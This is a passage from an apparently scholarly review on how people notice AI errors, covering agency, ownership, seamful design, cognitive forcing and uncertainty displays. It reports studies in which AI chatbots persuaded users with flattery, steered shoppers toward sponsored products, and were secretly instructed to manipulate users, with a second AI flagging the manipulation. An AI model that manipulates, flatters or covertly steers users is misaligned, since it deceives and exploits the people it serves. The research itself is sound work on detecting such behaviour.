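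Students in those earlier experiments could sometimes tell when the AI was wrong. The first question was always one they felt sure about, and when the AI disagreed with them on it, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the final question, which they felt unsure about, they no longer told true claims from false ones. People caught errors when they knew something that conflicted with them, as Naeem and Hauser's account of defeaters would predict.

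In all of these experiments, the AI was plainly separate from the user. Jones's assistant, for example, appeared in a chat window and contradicted its users. Weak checking therefore doesn't require feeling that an AI is part of oneself, though that feeling could still make the problem worse.

### Less involved and less careful

It could also make the problem better, because people may check less when an AI's work feels *less* like their own. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied how automation affects the sense of agency. They had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and engage it with a button. The system always detected the other aircraft, and the researchers varied who did the rest:

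1. The person chose, entered and engaged the heading.
2. The system chose it, and the person entered and engaged it.
3. The system chose and entered it, and the person only pressed the button.
4. The system did everything, and the person watched.

Afterwards, people estimated the time between engaging the heading and learning whether it had worked. As in Didion's experiments, the researchers took shorter estimates as a sign of more agency. With each step towards full automation, the estimates grew longer and people's ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre fell.

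Under the first three arrangements, people pressed the same button and the aircraft turned, but they felt less agency when the system had made the decision. This resembles what happens when someone approves an email that an AI has written. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI's questions than when they wrote without AI or gave it a prompt.

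Berberian and colleagues' *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* reports a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one reason operators perform badly when automation fails. It gives the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of operators who may have been unable to work out what was happening and take back control. But the study did not test whether people would catch a bad heading, and automation also takes away practice and information. A pilot who hasn't chosen the heading knows less about why it is right, which could make her worse at spotting a mistake even if she felt fully in control.

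So a user can feel less involved and also check less. In Shaw and Nave's description of surrender, the person gives up control but still treats the result as hers, which combines less agency with more ownership. A manager might feel that a report is hers because her name is on it, but also feel that she did very little to produce it. These two feelings could affect her checking in opposite ways.

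Help from AI often reduces psychological ownership, which *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes as coming to experience an object as an extension of the self. By that measure, AI writing usually doesn't feel much like part of oneself. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) reports that people feel less ownership of writing they produce with AI than of writing they produce alone, though they feel more when they contribute more. If ownership were the main cause of weak checking, people should be especially careful with text an AI has written for them.

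### When people have to answer for the result

A person who feels responsible for an AI's output has a reason to check it. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses described checking AI output before they used or shared it, especially when an outsider might challenge it. A sales and marketing lead looked for references even when the output seemed quite correct, so they could defend it. Another interviewee said they remained accountable even when the AI had contributed to the analysis.

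These are people's own accounts of their work, and nobody counted the errors they let through. The experiments with payment are more rigorous but less direct. Losing 10 cents for a wrong answer about a film gives people a personal stake in being right, but not the same stake as having to explain a wrong invoice to a customer.

This evidence seems to conflict with Trouche's finding that people go easy on arguments they take for their own, but timing might explain the difference. Trouche's participants had already given their answers, or believed they had, so rejecting the argument meant admitting a mistake. The sales lead checks the output before using it, when finding an error saves embarrassment. If so, the same sense of ownership could make someone careful while she is deciding whether to send a report and defensive once she has sent it.

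Checking may also produce a feeling of ownership. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) concludes that rejecting bad AI output can help people define their work and feel that it is theirs. People who didn't understand an output felt little responsibility for maintaining or defending it. So if a survey found that people who felt more ownership also checked more, it would not show which caused the other.

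Understanding also matters for responsibility. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) argues that only those who can check can bear responsibility, and that people can check AI's results only to a very limited extent. Holding someone responsible for a proof she can't follow might make her anxious without helping her find any mistakes in it.

### AI that resembles its user

*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of an AI that seems like oneself. It describes ProxyMe, a virtual reality prototype in which a user speaks through an avatar. The system transcribes what she says, has a language model rewrite or extend it, and plays the result as the avatar's next remark. The avatar can speak in a clone of her voice. Zhang and colleagues want to know when people experience the altered speech as their own.

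The researchers have built the system but have not yet reported a study with users. In the experiment they plan, the avatar will speak in the participant's cloned voice or a robotic one, and will repeat the participant's view, improve on it or reverse its conclusion. Participants will then rate their sense of agency and authorship. Reversing the conclusion would be a good test of scrutiny if the researchers also recorded whether people objected, but they mention only ratings in their plan. The prototype takes about 11.6 seconds to respond. Shibuya's participants stopped feeling that a virtual hand was theirs after a delay of a third of a second. People may tolerate longer gaps in conversation, but this delay may still be too long for the avatar's voice to feel like their own.

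Other researchers have built chatbots that imitate their users, called *self-clones*. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), many participants felt that their self-clone's advice closely mirrored their own behaviour, and said this made them more receptive to it. We would expect this if self-like AI weakened scrutiny, but being receptive to good advice isn't a fault, and the finding doesn't show that people would miss bad advice.

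In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied similarity more precisely. They measured the values of 121 people and gave each three AI advisers for eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite.

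People chose to consult this last adviser most often, 40% of the time. They seem to have wanted an adviser that shared their values but might tell them something new. When asked which adviser they would use for related tasks, people chose none 12% of the time if the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf. Shared values therefore weren't enough for people to let an adviser act for them. But the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study couldn't measure whether people missed errors.

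Similarity can even make people suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), many people who talked with an AI that adapted to their views and complimented them became sceptical of it. One said that an AI that always agrees might not get people to think critically. But Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion. People may resent flattery only when they notice it, and otherwise enjoy it.

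Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that designers should model AI as part of its user's self, and they list cognitive surrender among the risks. They suggest measuring how closely the user and the AI are coupled by how much one can learn about the user's decisions from the AI's. This would not measure scrutiny, because the user's decisions would match the AI's whether the user copied them or checked each one and found it right.

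None of these studies isolates the effect of an AI's feeling like oneself on how well people catch its errors. Researchers don't appear to have run such an experiment yet.

### An experiment that could settle it

Suppose participants answer calls for a hotel, and an AI finishes their sentences aloud. When a caller asks about parking, the participant says "Let me see" and the AI supplies the rest. She hears the AI's words before the caller does and has a few seconds to block them by pressing a button. She can also open a list of the hotel's prices and rules to check any claim.

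Half of the participants hear the AI speak in a clone of their own voice, and the other half hear it speak in a stranger's equally natural voice. Using ProxyMe's robotic voice for comparison would make it hard to tell whether people reacted to hearing their own voice or to hearing a human one. All participants know that an AI chooses the words, and both groups hear the same words, delays and errors. The researchers also introduce the AI to both groups in the same way. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) notes that designers can present a self-clone as an equal or as someone more knowledgeable, which might change how far people trust it.

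Having people write more of the instructions would be another way to increase ownership. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people felt that stories were more their own when they wrote longer prompts. But they would also have thought harder about the material, and that alone might help them catch errors.

The experiment would run as follows:

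1. Participants practise for several days with an AI that is always right, and learn after each call that it was.
2. They rate how far the AI's words feel like their own and how far they feel in control.
3. They hear 200 completions, of which 100 would make the caller more likely to book and 100 less likely. In each hundred, 20 are false.
4. They earn money for each booking and lose a fixed amount for each false statement that reaches a caller.
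5. They repeat the ratings.

A false promise of free parking helps the participant's immediate goal, while a false report that the pool is closed harms it. Helpful and harmful false statements are equally common, unlike the interference in Delahaye's finger game. Participants would still have more reason to stop a harmful error, because it also loses them a booking, but the researchers can compare the two voices separately for each kind of error.

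The software would count correct and mistaken uses of the button, and the researchers could calculate sensitivity and leniency from these counts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses similar counts, which it calls corrective and detrimental overrides. The researchers would also record how often people opened the list, since someone may look up a fact and still be reluctant to object.

The explanations predict different results:

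| Why people don't check | Effect of hearing one's own voice | A further change that should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority | None, or less leniency if the AI now seems less expert | Introducing the AI as a trainee |
| Saved effort | None | Making the list slower to open |
| Fluent wording | None | Having the AI express doubt |
| A record of being right | None | Including errors in the practice calls |
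| It feels like oneself | More leniency, lower sensitivity or both | Strengthening or weakening felt ownership |

If feeling responsible makes people check, the participant's own voice should instead make her open the list more often and become more sensitive to errors. The effect should be larger if she has to justify her replies to a supervisor.

Comparing the two kinds of error helps to separate these possibilities further. If people overlook errors that serve their goal, they should miss false promises of free parking more often than false reports about the pool, in both voices. If they overlook such errors mainly when the help also feels like their own doing, the gap between the two error rates should be wider with their own voice. Responsibility should help them catch both kinds. If the cause is deference, effort, fluency or a good record, there is no particular reason to expect the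 voice to change the gap.

The ratings taken before the test matter because stopping a false statement might itself make the conversation feel more like one's own. They would also show whether the cloned voice had increased ownership. It might not, since Zhang and colleagues warn that people may feel alienated by a clone that sounds slightly different from their real voice. If ownership did not increase, finding no difference in scrutiny would not be evidence about the effect of self-like AI.

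Even with a convincing voice, two opposite effects might cancel out in the average. Some people might take less care because the AI sounds like them, while others take more because the caller will think they said it. The records of who opened the list would help show this, because the first group would look things up less often than people who heard a stranger's voice, and the second group more often.

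## How can an interface stay noticeable without getting in the way?

Designers have good reason to want an interface to go unnoticed, because attention is limited and a person who has to think about a door handle has less of it for where she is going. Wheeler illustrates this ideal with Steve Krug's book on web design, *Don't Make Me Think*, and the philosopher Alva Noë's remark about doorknobs: "If you even notice the knob, it's potentially bad design". Heidegger's carpenter notices his hammer only when something is wrong with it, but Wheeler points out that an interface can draw attention while working exactly as its designers intended.

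Companies sell AI on the same promise. In *Seamful XAI* (2022), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues quote a vice-president at a financial technology company who told customers they wouldn't have to think about the product: "One click, that's it. Plug and play! It's frictionless!"

Wheeler's counterexample is Tableau, a program that turns data into charts in a few clicks. It will draw any chart that fits the type of data, so a beginner can make an unhelpful one without difficulty. Leon Reicherts and Yvonne Rogers added a chat interface, operated by a hidden person, that prompted beginners about their choice of chart and guided them through it. They concluded that clicking suits people who know what they are looking for, while conversation suits unfamiliar or open-ended problems.

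On familiar tasks, a smooth interface works best, but an AI system can still make strange mistakes. Wheeler doubts that demands to make all such systems intrusive would succeed, because they so often outperform human experts.

### When attention to the device defeats its purpose

Some people need their devices to go unnoticed. A blind man who had to think about the pressure of his cane on his palm would learn less about the kerb, and Bach-y-Rita's users stopped perceiving the scene when they attended to the vibrations. Someone who has to supervise every grip of a prosthetic hand can't easily pour coffee and talk at the same time. A person who speaks through a computer is already slower than the people around her, who may not wait while she confirms each phrase. Amna, in the earlier story, returned EarSpeak because it demanded constant attention. A rule that AI must always stay noticeable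 would be hardest on the people who depend on it all day.

Designers can let a device go unnoticed while it conveys what its user does or senses, and still make some of what it adds noticeable. A cane conveys the bump of the kerb. An older speech device speaks the words its user selected, but one with a language model may add a sentence she hadn't thought of. A prosthetic hand that tightens around a slipping glass serves an aim its user already has, and she will see if it fails. If the hand let go because its software had classified the glass as too hot, it would be acting on a judgement she might not share.

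EarSpeak is a hard case because the word "door" is both how its user perceives the door and a claim that could be wrong. Marking every such word as a claim would ruin the device. It may be better to leave some of the checking to other times and other people, as most of us have our eyes tested every few years and don't doubt each thing we see in between. Independent testers could try EarSpeak on thousands of kerbs and bottles before anyone relied on it, and its user could compare it with her cane now and then.

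### Road signs and shopping trolleys

For devices that should stay noticeable, Wheeler looks for a "sweet spot" between disappearing and intruding, and he finds a model in Heidegger's discussion of signs. Heidegger's own example is the south wind, which someone who knows the weather can take as a sign of rain. Another example is a driver on her way to Edinburgh Castle who sees a sign pointing right. She notices the sign and becomes aware that she must use her own skill to make the turn, but her driving isn't interrupted. If she thought the castle was to the left, she could become conscious of the conflict and decide what to believe.

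Many computer displays already work at the edge of attention. Pousman and Stasko, in *A Taxonomy of Ambient Information Systems*, describe displays that people can ignore most of the time and focus on when they want to. Wheeler's example is a display that clips onto the handle of a supermarket trolley. Kalnikaitë, Rogers and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *How to Nudge In Situ*. As Wheeler describes it, when shoppers scanned a product's barcode, the number of lights showed how far the food had travelled, their colour showed whether it was organic, and a cartoon face showed how the shopper's choices compared with a social norm, such as other people's food miles. The display deliberately showed little information. Todd, Rogers and Payne (2011), in *Nudging the trolley in the supermarket*, warn that too much information can distract or overwhelm shoppers who are short of time.

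Shoppers found the display intuitive and said it didn't disturb their shopping, though it slowed them down. They scanned more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy. Wheeler takes both findings as signs that the display was open to critical assessment.

These findings are weak evidence for Wheeler's reading. Scanning barcodes takes time, so people could have slowed down without thinking critically. And a shopper who sees an unhappy face and looks for beans from nearer home has accepted the display's rating of her first choice. If she were questioning the display, she would ask whether the mileage was right, or why other shoppers' habits should be her standard. Kalnikaitë's team wanted to change what people bought, and succeeded. Shoppers chose products that had travelled less, and felt guilty when their whole trolley compared badly with the norm. To test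 Wheeler's reading, researchers could make the display show a low mileage for some products whose packets name a distant country, and count how many shoppers object.

Designers often want a display both to make people think and to push them toward a particular choice. *Ambient influence*, by Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues, describes a workplace installation meant to get people to take the stairs and to reflect on the choice between the stairs and the lift. These aims can conflict, since someone who reflects may decide that she is tired and take the lift.

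A noticeable display can also serve the shop more than the shopper. Armstrong, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports on research into trolleys with AI-powered screens at a German supermarket chain. Over a month, the researchers compared 9,422 shopping sessions in which people used the screen with 2,996 in which they didn't. Those who used it spent 32% more on average, but nobody was assigned to use it, so they may have already planned a bigger shop. Still, one of the researchers suggested that supermarkets promote higher-end items in the afternoons and at weekends, when the screen's users spent most. A shopper could be aware of such a screen without knowing why it recommended a more expensive product.

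### Confidence, conspicuous failure and expertise

Naeem and Hauser object that Wheeler doesn't explain how to find the right balance between keeping an interface noticeable and keeping it out of the way. They would accept people no longer noticing most AI, as long as something draws their attention back to it when it goes wrong.

One of their suggestions is that EarSpeak should say how confident it is, as well as what it has identified. If it added a percentage to every word, its user would soon stop listening to them, so it would probably have to mention its confidence only when it was low. Suppose it names 2,000 objects a day and gets 20 wrong. It says "maybe" before the 40 names it is least confident in, and 10 of the errors are among them. A name with "maybe" is then wrong one time in four, often enough to make it worth checking the object with a tap of the cane. But the other 10 errors,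 which would include drain cleaner that the software confidently classifies as water, come without a warning. Names without "maybe" are wrong only once in 196 times, compared with once in 100 for all names together, so she has even less reason to doubt them.

Naeem and Hauser also want AI to make its failures obvious. If part of EarSpeak stopped working and it kept offering its best guesses, its user could come to believe them without noticing, which is a reason to prefer a version that shuts down. They mention the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO, which often announces that it isn't working properly. The principle is sound, but sudden silence could endanger a blind woman halfway across a road. EarSpeak could instead tell her that it had stopped naming objects and continue to warn her of traffic, if the part that detects traffic still worked.

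Naeem and Hauser would require users of expert systems to be experts themselves, because a cardiologist has the knowledge to recognise a dangerous suggestion about a vein. This makes sense for surgical software, and it implies that hospitals must keep training surgeons who can operate without it. It helps little with general chatbots, which people consult about what they don't know. For everyone else, Naeem and Hauser recommend broad general knowledge, some education in how AI fails, and laws or norms that make companies disclose how they trained their systems and on what data.

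Naeem and Hauser agree with Wheeler that AI prone to subtle errors should stay noticeable. Users can't identify which systems these are, because they don't notice subtle errors. Developers or outside testers would have to measure each system's error rate and decide what rate is acceptable. The limit should be lower for a system that names medicines than for one that names cups.

### Showing the seams

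Computer scientists reached a similar position. *Ubiquitous computing*, the project of building computers into everyday surroundings, aimed for seamlessness, where devices, networks and software work together so well that nobody notices the joins. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining AI models to non-experts, Mark Weiser advocated systems with "beautiful seams" instead, and Matthew Chalmers and colleagues developed the idea into *seamful design*. Inman and Ribes later argued that seamful and seamless design are compatible. No system can reveal everything, so designers always have to choose which joins to show.

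The standard example is a map of the Wi-Fi signal in a home. A person who knows that the signal is weak in the kitchen can take her video call in the bedroom. She doesn't need to know how a router works, and she can forget about the network during the call.

In AI, Ehsan and colleagues define a seam as a mismatch between what developers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system. They imagine a loan officer, Nadia, whose software rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the factors behind its decision, and none looks wrong to her. But the software was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia had known about the mismatch, she could have asked for a manual review.

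This partly answers Wheeler's doubt that an interface could present a neural network's reasoning in a form people can evaluate. Even if Nadia doesn't follow the reasoning, knowing that the software is applying an old rule gives her a reason to distrust its output (an undercutting defeater), whatever she thinks of Ahmed's finances.

Ehsan and colleagues propose that designers find seams like this:

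1. They ask what could go wrong when people use the system.
2. They ask what they themselves might do to *cause* that failure, at each stage from collecting data to updating the finished product. They write down each seam as a gap between what they expected and what could really happen.
3. They show users the seams that would help them act on the AI's output, reject it or adapt it to another purpose, and may hide the rest.

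The researchers tried the process with 43 AI practitioners and users, in sessions that averaged 65 minutes. They asked participants to treat space on the card that would display the seams as scarce, and to justify each seam they included. They report that the process helped people foresee harms and trace their causes. They didn't test whether loan officers with such a card would overturn more wrong rejections, or whether they would also overturn more correct ones.

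Others have adopted the idea. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) recommends explanations that prompt people to reflect rather than accept, for example by asking them what would happen if some detail were different. *Sensible AI* (2022) suggests showing doctors a predicted diagnosis alongside similar cases that ended in different diagnoses, but cautions against overloading them. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) includes seamful design in its proposals for large language models. Georgia Tech (2024) reports that Ehsan is working with cybersecurity, healthcare and sales companies that are adopting the process.

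Seams mostly improve explanatory transparency. Nadia could know about the old rule and still click through a rejection on a busy afternoon, so it matters when she sees the information. She would soon stop noticing a warning that appeared on every application, but one that appeared only for applicants with four or five loans would be more likely to catch her attention when she needed it. Another limit is that designers can show only the seams they know about. The process could uncover an outdated rule, but probably not the one sugary cereal that a network misclassifies as healthy.

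### Treating the AI as part of the self

Gutoreva and colleagues seem to take the opposite approach, since they want designers to model AI as part of its user. They argue that safety has to come from *co-regulation* rather than from constraining a separate machine. In co-regulation, the person and the AI form one system and each restrains the other. The person remains responsible for goals, value judgements and interpreting context, while the AI searches for patterns and calculates.

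The paper recommends that systems show where information came from when possible, communicate uncertainty, let people compare sources, and prompt them to verify information when the stakes are high. It also recommends letting users see what the AI is focusing on.

Each of these recommendations treats the AI as a source that its user can tell apart from herself. She can't compare its answer with a newspaper's unless she knows which answer is the AI's. The paper bases its advice on source monitoring and on *epistemic vigilance*, people's ability to judge whether *other* speakers are competent and honest. So "part of self" works best as advice to designers and researchers to study the person and the AI together. Making the AI feel like part of its user would undermine the paper's own recommendations.

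Gutoreva and colleagues also draw on a theory that AI now acts as a "System 0", filtering information and options before conscious thought begins, at a level they say ordinary oversight can't reach. If that is right, regulation from within has the same problem, because the software that selects what a person sees would also select when to suggest that she verify something, much as Utto's house filtered his emails. Someone other than the user and the software would have to test what the software was leaving out. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence yet for System 0 and that nobody has directly validated their own framework.

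It does borrow a distinction that designers could use, between delegating too much or too little overall and failing to recognise which cases to delegate. These resemble problems of leniency and sensitivity, respectively. A prompt to verify might make people delegate less without making them better at choosing when to delegate.

### Glasses that suggest replies

Suppose a freelance photographer wears glasses that listen to her conversations and show suggested replies at the edge of one lens. A café owner asks her to photograph a new menu. The glasses could offer several kinds of help, which shouldn't all look the same.

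| What the glasses contribute | Example | During the conversation | In the record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer sound and readable text | Reducing the noise of the coffee machine | Unnoticed, unless a name or number is unclear | Nothing |
| A word she is looking for | "Overhead" | Visible but unmarked | Nothing, unless she wants it |
| A fact from her own files | She is free on the 14th | Marked with its source and date | The fact and its source |
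| A claim from elsewhere | Similar jobs cost about £700 | Marked as the AI's, with its source | The claim and its source |
| An opinion, price or promise | Offering to do it for £600 | Shown as a question, with a signal to pause | The suggestion, beside what she agreed to |

The noise reduction and the missing word help with something she already means to do, and she would know at once if the word was wrong. But she may have nothing to check the claim about prices against. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design blueprint for glasses and headsets that add computer images to the user's surroundings, proposes badges for such cases. A firefighter arriving at a building, for instance, would see which details the dispatcher had confirmed and which the AI had inferred.

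An "AI" badge alone may not be enough. If a printing company had paid to have the glasses recommend its menus, the photographer would need to know that too.

If the calendar updates overnight, it won't include the wedding she agreed to photograph this morning. The glasses could show "Free on the 14th, as of midnight", but only when somebody proposes a date.

When she is about to quote a price or make a promise, the glasses should probably show a note such as "Price? Your last menu job was £750", which gives her the relevant fact and leaves the offer to her. If they showed a finished sentence such as "I can do it for £600", she could read it aloud before deciding whether she meant it. This is a guess based on the writing experiments, in which suggestions inside people's own drafts shifted their opinions. Those experiments did not compare ready-made sentences with notes. Zindulka's participants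 often claimed a chatbot's idea as their own after putting it into their own words, so notes might protect her judgement at the time but confuse her memory a week later, which is one reason to keep a record.

Deciding when to interrupt is partly a matter of costs. An interruption is worth making when

p × r × L > k

where p is the chance that she is about to act on a mistake, r is the chance that interrupting would prevent it, L is the loss if it doesn't, and k is the cost of the interruption. Suppose an awkward pause is as bad as losing £2, and interrupting works half the time. If the glasses might have the name of a film wrong, with a 10% chance of error and a loss of £5, the left side is only 25p, and they should stay quiet. If she is about to accept a date that might clash with another job, with a 5% chance of error and a loss of £600, it is £15, and they should interrupt. In fact, with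 £600 at stake, an interruption is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 150. The glasses therefore don't need a precise estimate of their own reliability, which is fortunate, since AI can be confidently wrong. A simple rule to pause before dates, prices and promises would do most of the work.

Piumsomboon suggests that an AI carrying out tasks should propose an action, wait for approval and allow people to reverse it. A spoken promise is harder to take back, so the pause has to come before she speaks. A brief vibration during a gap in the conversation would be less disruptive than a box of text while the café owner is talking. If the glasses lose track of the conversation, they should show that they have stopped. Otherwise, she might not be able to tell whether an empty lens meant that they had stopped or that there was nothing to add, the same ambiguity Amna faced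 when EarSpeak was silent.

That evening, the photographer could open a short list of the claims and commitments the glasses had suggested, showing where each came from and whether she appeared to use it. If the source for the £700 figure turned out to be ten years old, she could find every conversation where it had appeared. The list should include suggestions she never used, because a pattern in them, such as prices that were always low, might not be visible in any single conversation. It needn't keep everything the café owner said.

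Now suppose that the wearer has had a stroke and struggles to find words. She uses the glasses to order lunch, talk to her grandchildren and see her doctor. For her, the suggested words are closer to a cane than to advice, and a signal at every phrase would slow her conversations down again. She should be able to turn off nearly all of the marks and set her own threshold for interruptions. She might still want to be interrupted when the glasses suggest telling the doctor "No, no side effects" and she hasn't said that she has none.

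## Which design measures help users catch errors?

Nobody has tested the photographer's glasses, but researchers have tried similar measures on other AI systems. They have asked people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, attached critical questions to its output, displayed its uncertainty, labelled sources and given warnings. A good measure helps people tell wrong answers from right ones instead of just making them suspicious of everything.

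In nearly all of these experiments, the AI was clearly a separate adviser, in a chat window or beside the task. Conclusions about an AI that feels like part of its user are therefore inferences, and some of the measures would be hard to use with such an AI.

### Answering before the AI does

People who see an AI's answer straight away may never form their own view. *Cognitive forcing* is meant to prevent this, for example by making them commit to an answer first or wait to see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. The most effective versions also tended to frustrate people most. On average, forcing helped people more if they had a high *need for cognition*, a willingness to do mental work that nobody requires, so it may be least helpful to those who are disinclined to check the AI's answers.

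*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports later, less encouraging results from three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI system gave the right answer for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's prediction beside the photographs. For other pairs, they answered first, saw the prediction only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer.

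The table is calculated from the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report. A prediction counts as rejected if the person's final answer differed from it.

| | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions rejected | d′ | c | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction beside the photographs | 72% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 92.3% |
| Answer first, prediction only after a disagreement | 62% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 93.2% |

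Answering first left sensitivity about the same and made people slightly more lenient. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the two arrangements, but people did better with either than without the AI. Answering first added little work, since people had to give a second answer for only about 15% of the pairs.

People handled visible disagreements with the AI well, switching to its answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. But about a quarter of the AI's wrong predictions matched the person's own first answer. In those cases the software showed nothing, and the mistake went uncorrected.

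In another of the experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's prediction, and did so for 27% of the pairs. Compared with seeing every prediction, this made them less accurate when the AI was right and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong. They used the AI less but did not get better at judging when to use it.

Designers can also hold back part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) notes that complete ones worked better. It also cites five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people, in which explanations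 reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. A complete explanation may help because it makes checking easy. For example, someone who can see every step of a proposed route can add up the distances.

Requiring users to answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't suit many interfaces that feel like part of the user. A blind woman can't name an object before her smart glasses do, because she relies on them to identify it. A writing assistant could wait until its user had finished a sentence and comment only if its own version differed, but it would then no longer complete sentences for her.

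### Questions attached to the AI's work

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to question people's work as well as help with it. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025), he describes *provocations*, short critiques and alternatives that an AI system places beside a document. In his example, Clara is writing a packaging proposal for the drinks company she works for. The provocations point out fallacies and offer counterarguments instead of completing her ideas. She decides that one is useful but needs no response. Sarkar counts this as a success because she understood her work well enough to decide not to act on the criticism.

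That is reasonable, but someone who dismissed every provocation unread would look much the same to an observer. To tell them apart, researchers have to plant errors and see who finds them. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) gave provocations to some of 24 people who were using AI to draw up shortlists. They concluded that the provocations prompted critical thinking, but they did not measure who caught errors, and they left measuring the size of the effect to later work.

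Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review five pieces of AI writing, such as a summary of product reviews, along with the plan the AI had followed for each. They planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the text. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of its plan. A second group had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

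People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound outputs or in how demanding they found the work overall.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. It found that the question about assumptions roughly halved the odds of a correct verdict compared with no question. But it also found that people judged faulty outputs more accurately than sound ones, while the simple averages show the opposite. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong verdicts. If so, the question helped rather than harmed, so the experiment doesn't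 show whether designers should add it.

The study does show that users' opinions are a poor guide to how well a measure works. People who answered both questions found them more helpful than the other groups found theirs, but were not significantly more accurate. In separate interviews with 12 people, one person who had only skimmed a draft went back to the plan when asked about assumptions, and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. Another said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

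There is better evidence that questions can improve sensitivity in simpler tasks. Sarkar cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which people judged the logic of statements better when an AI system asked them questions than when it gave explanations. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing may sometimes worsen automation bias.

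### Showing doubt and showing sources

Kokje's third experiment comes close to testing the effect of displaying an AI's uncertainty. Its 77 participants always saw the AI's decision on whether two faces matched. The AI's rating of the faces' similarity appeared either automatically or only if they pressed a key. The AI classified any pair rated above 60% as a match, so a rating of 61% showed that the decision was close.

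People asked to see the similarity rating for 20% of the AI's wrong predictions and 12% of its right ones, so their doubts were partly justified. After seeing it, they tended to reject the AI's prediction more often. This made them significantly less accurate when the AI was right and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong, so the ratings did not help overall. Three earlier studies that Kokje and colleagues cite also found that similarity ratings didn't reduce reliance on wrong advice.

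A similarity rating is an awkward way to express doubt because people have to work out that 61% means "not sure". The plain wording mentioned earlier, "I'm not sure, but", is easier to understand and made people less likely to accept wrong answers. To find out whether it improves sensitivity, researchers also need to count how many right answers it leads people to reject.

Another approach is to have an AI describe a situation without recommending anything. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI system led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged features of a case, such as a risk of violence, their decisions remained as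 unbiased as they were without AI. But people can also disregard a flag when the AI is right, so this result shows that flags limit an AI's influence without showing that they help people tell when it is wrong.

Labels showing where content came from seem to do little by themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter of people noticed that it was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its influence. Hedrih reports that labelling political messages as AI-generated made no difference either. A label identifies the source of a claim but gives no reason to think this particular claim is wrong.

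Source marks may be more useful later, when someone like the man with the wrong painkiller doses needs to find the advice to distrust. Marks within a person's own draft might also prevent some of the confusion Zindulka's participants showed a week later. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether such marks help writers catch errors, although people would most need them with a writing assistant that feels like part of themselves.

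### Warnings and a barking dog

Pereira's participants got better at spotting an added word, and did not just reject more words, after learning that someone had altered their file. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings about a chatbot that tried to influence its users. They had 150 people in the United States use it to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation on social media. They secretly instructed the chatbot to manipulate users in 10 of its 28 messages, for instance by flattering them or by describing one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence.

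A second AI system read the conversation. In two of the five groups, when this system detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and the person saw a message with the name of the suspected technique and a prompt to reconsider. Two other groups learnt about the manipulation techniques beforehand but received no warnings during the conversation.

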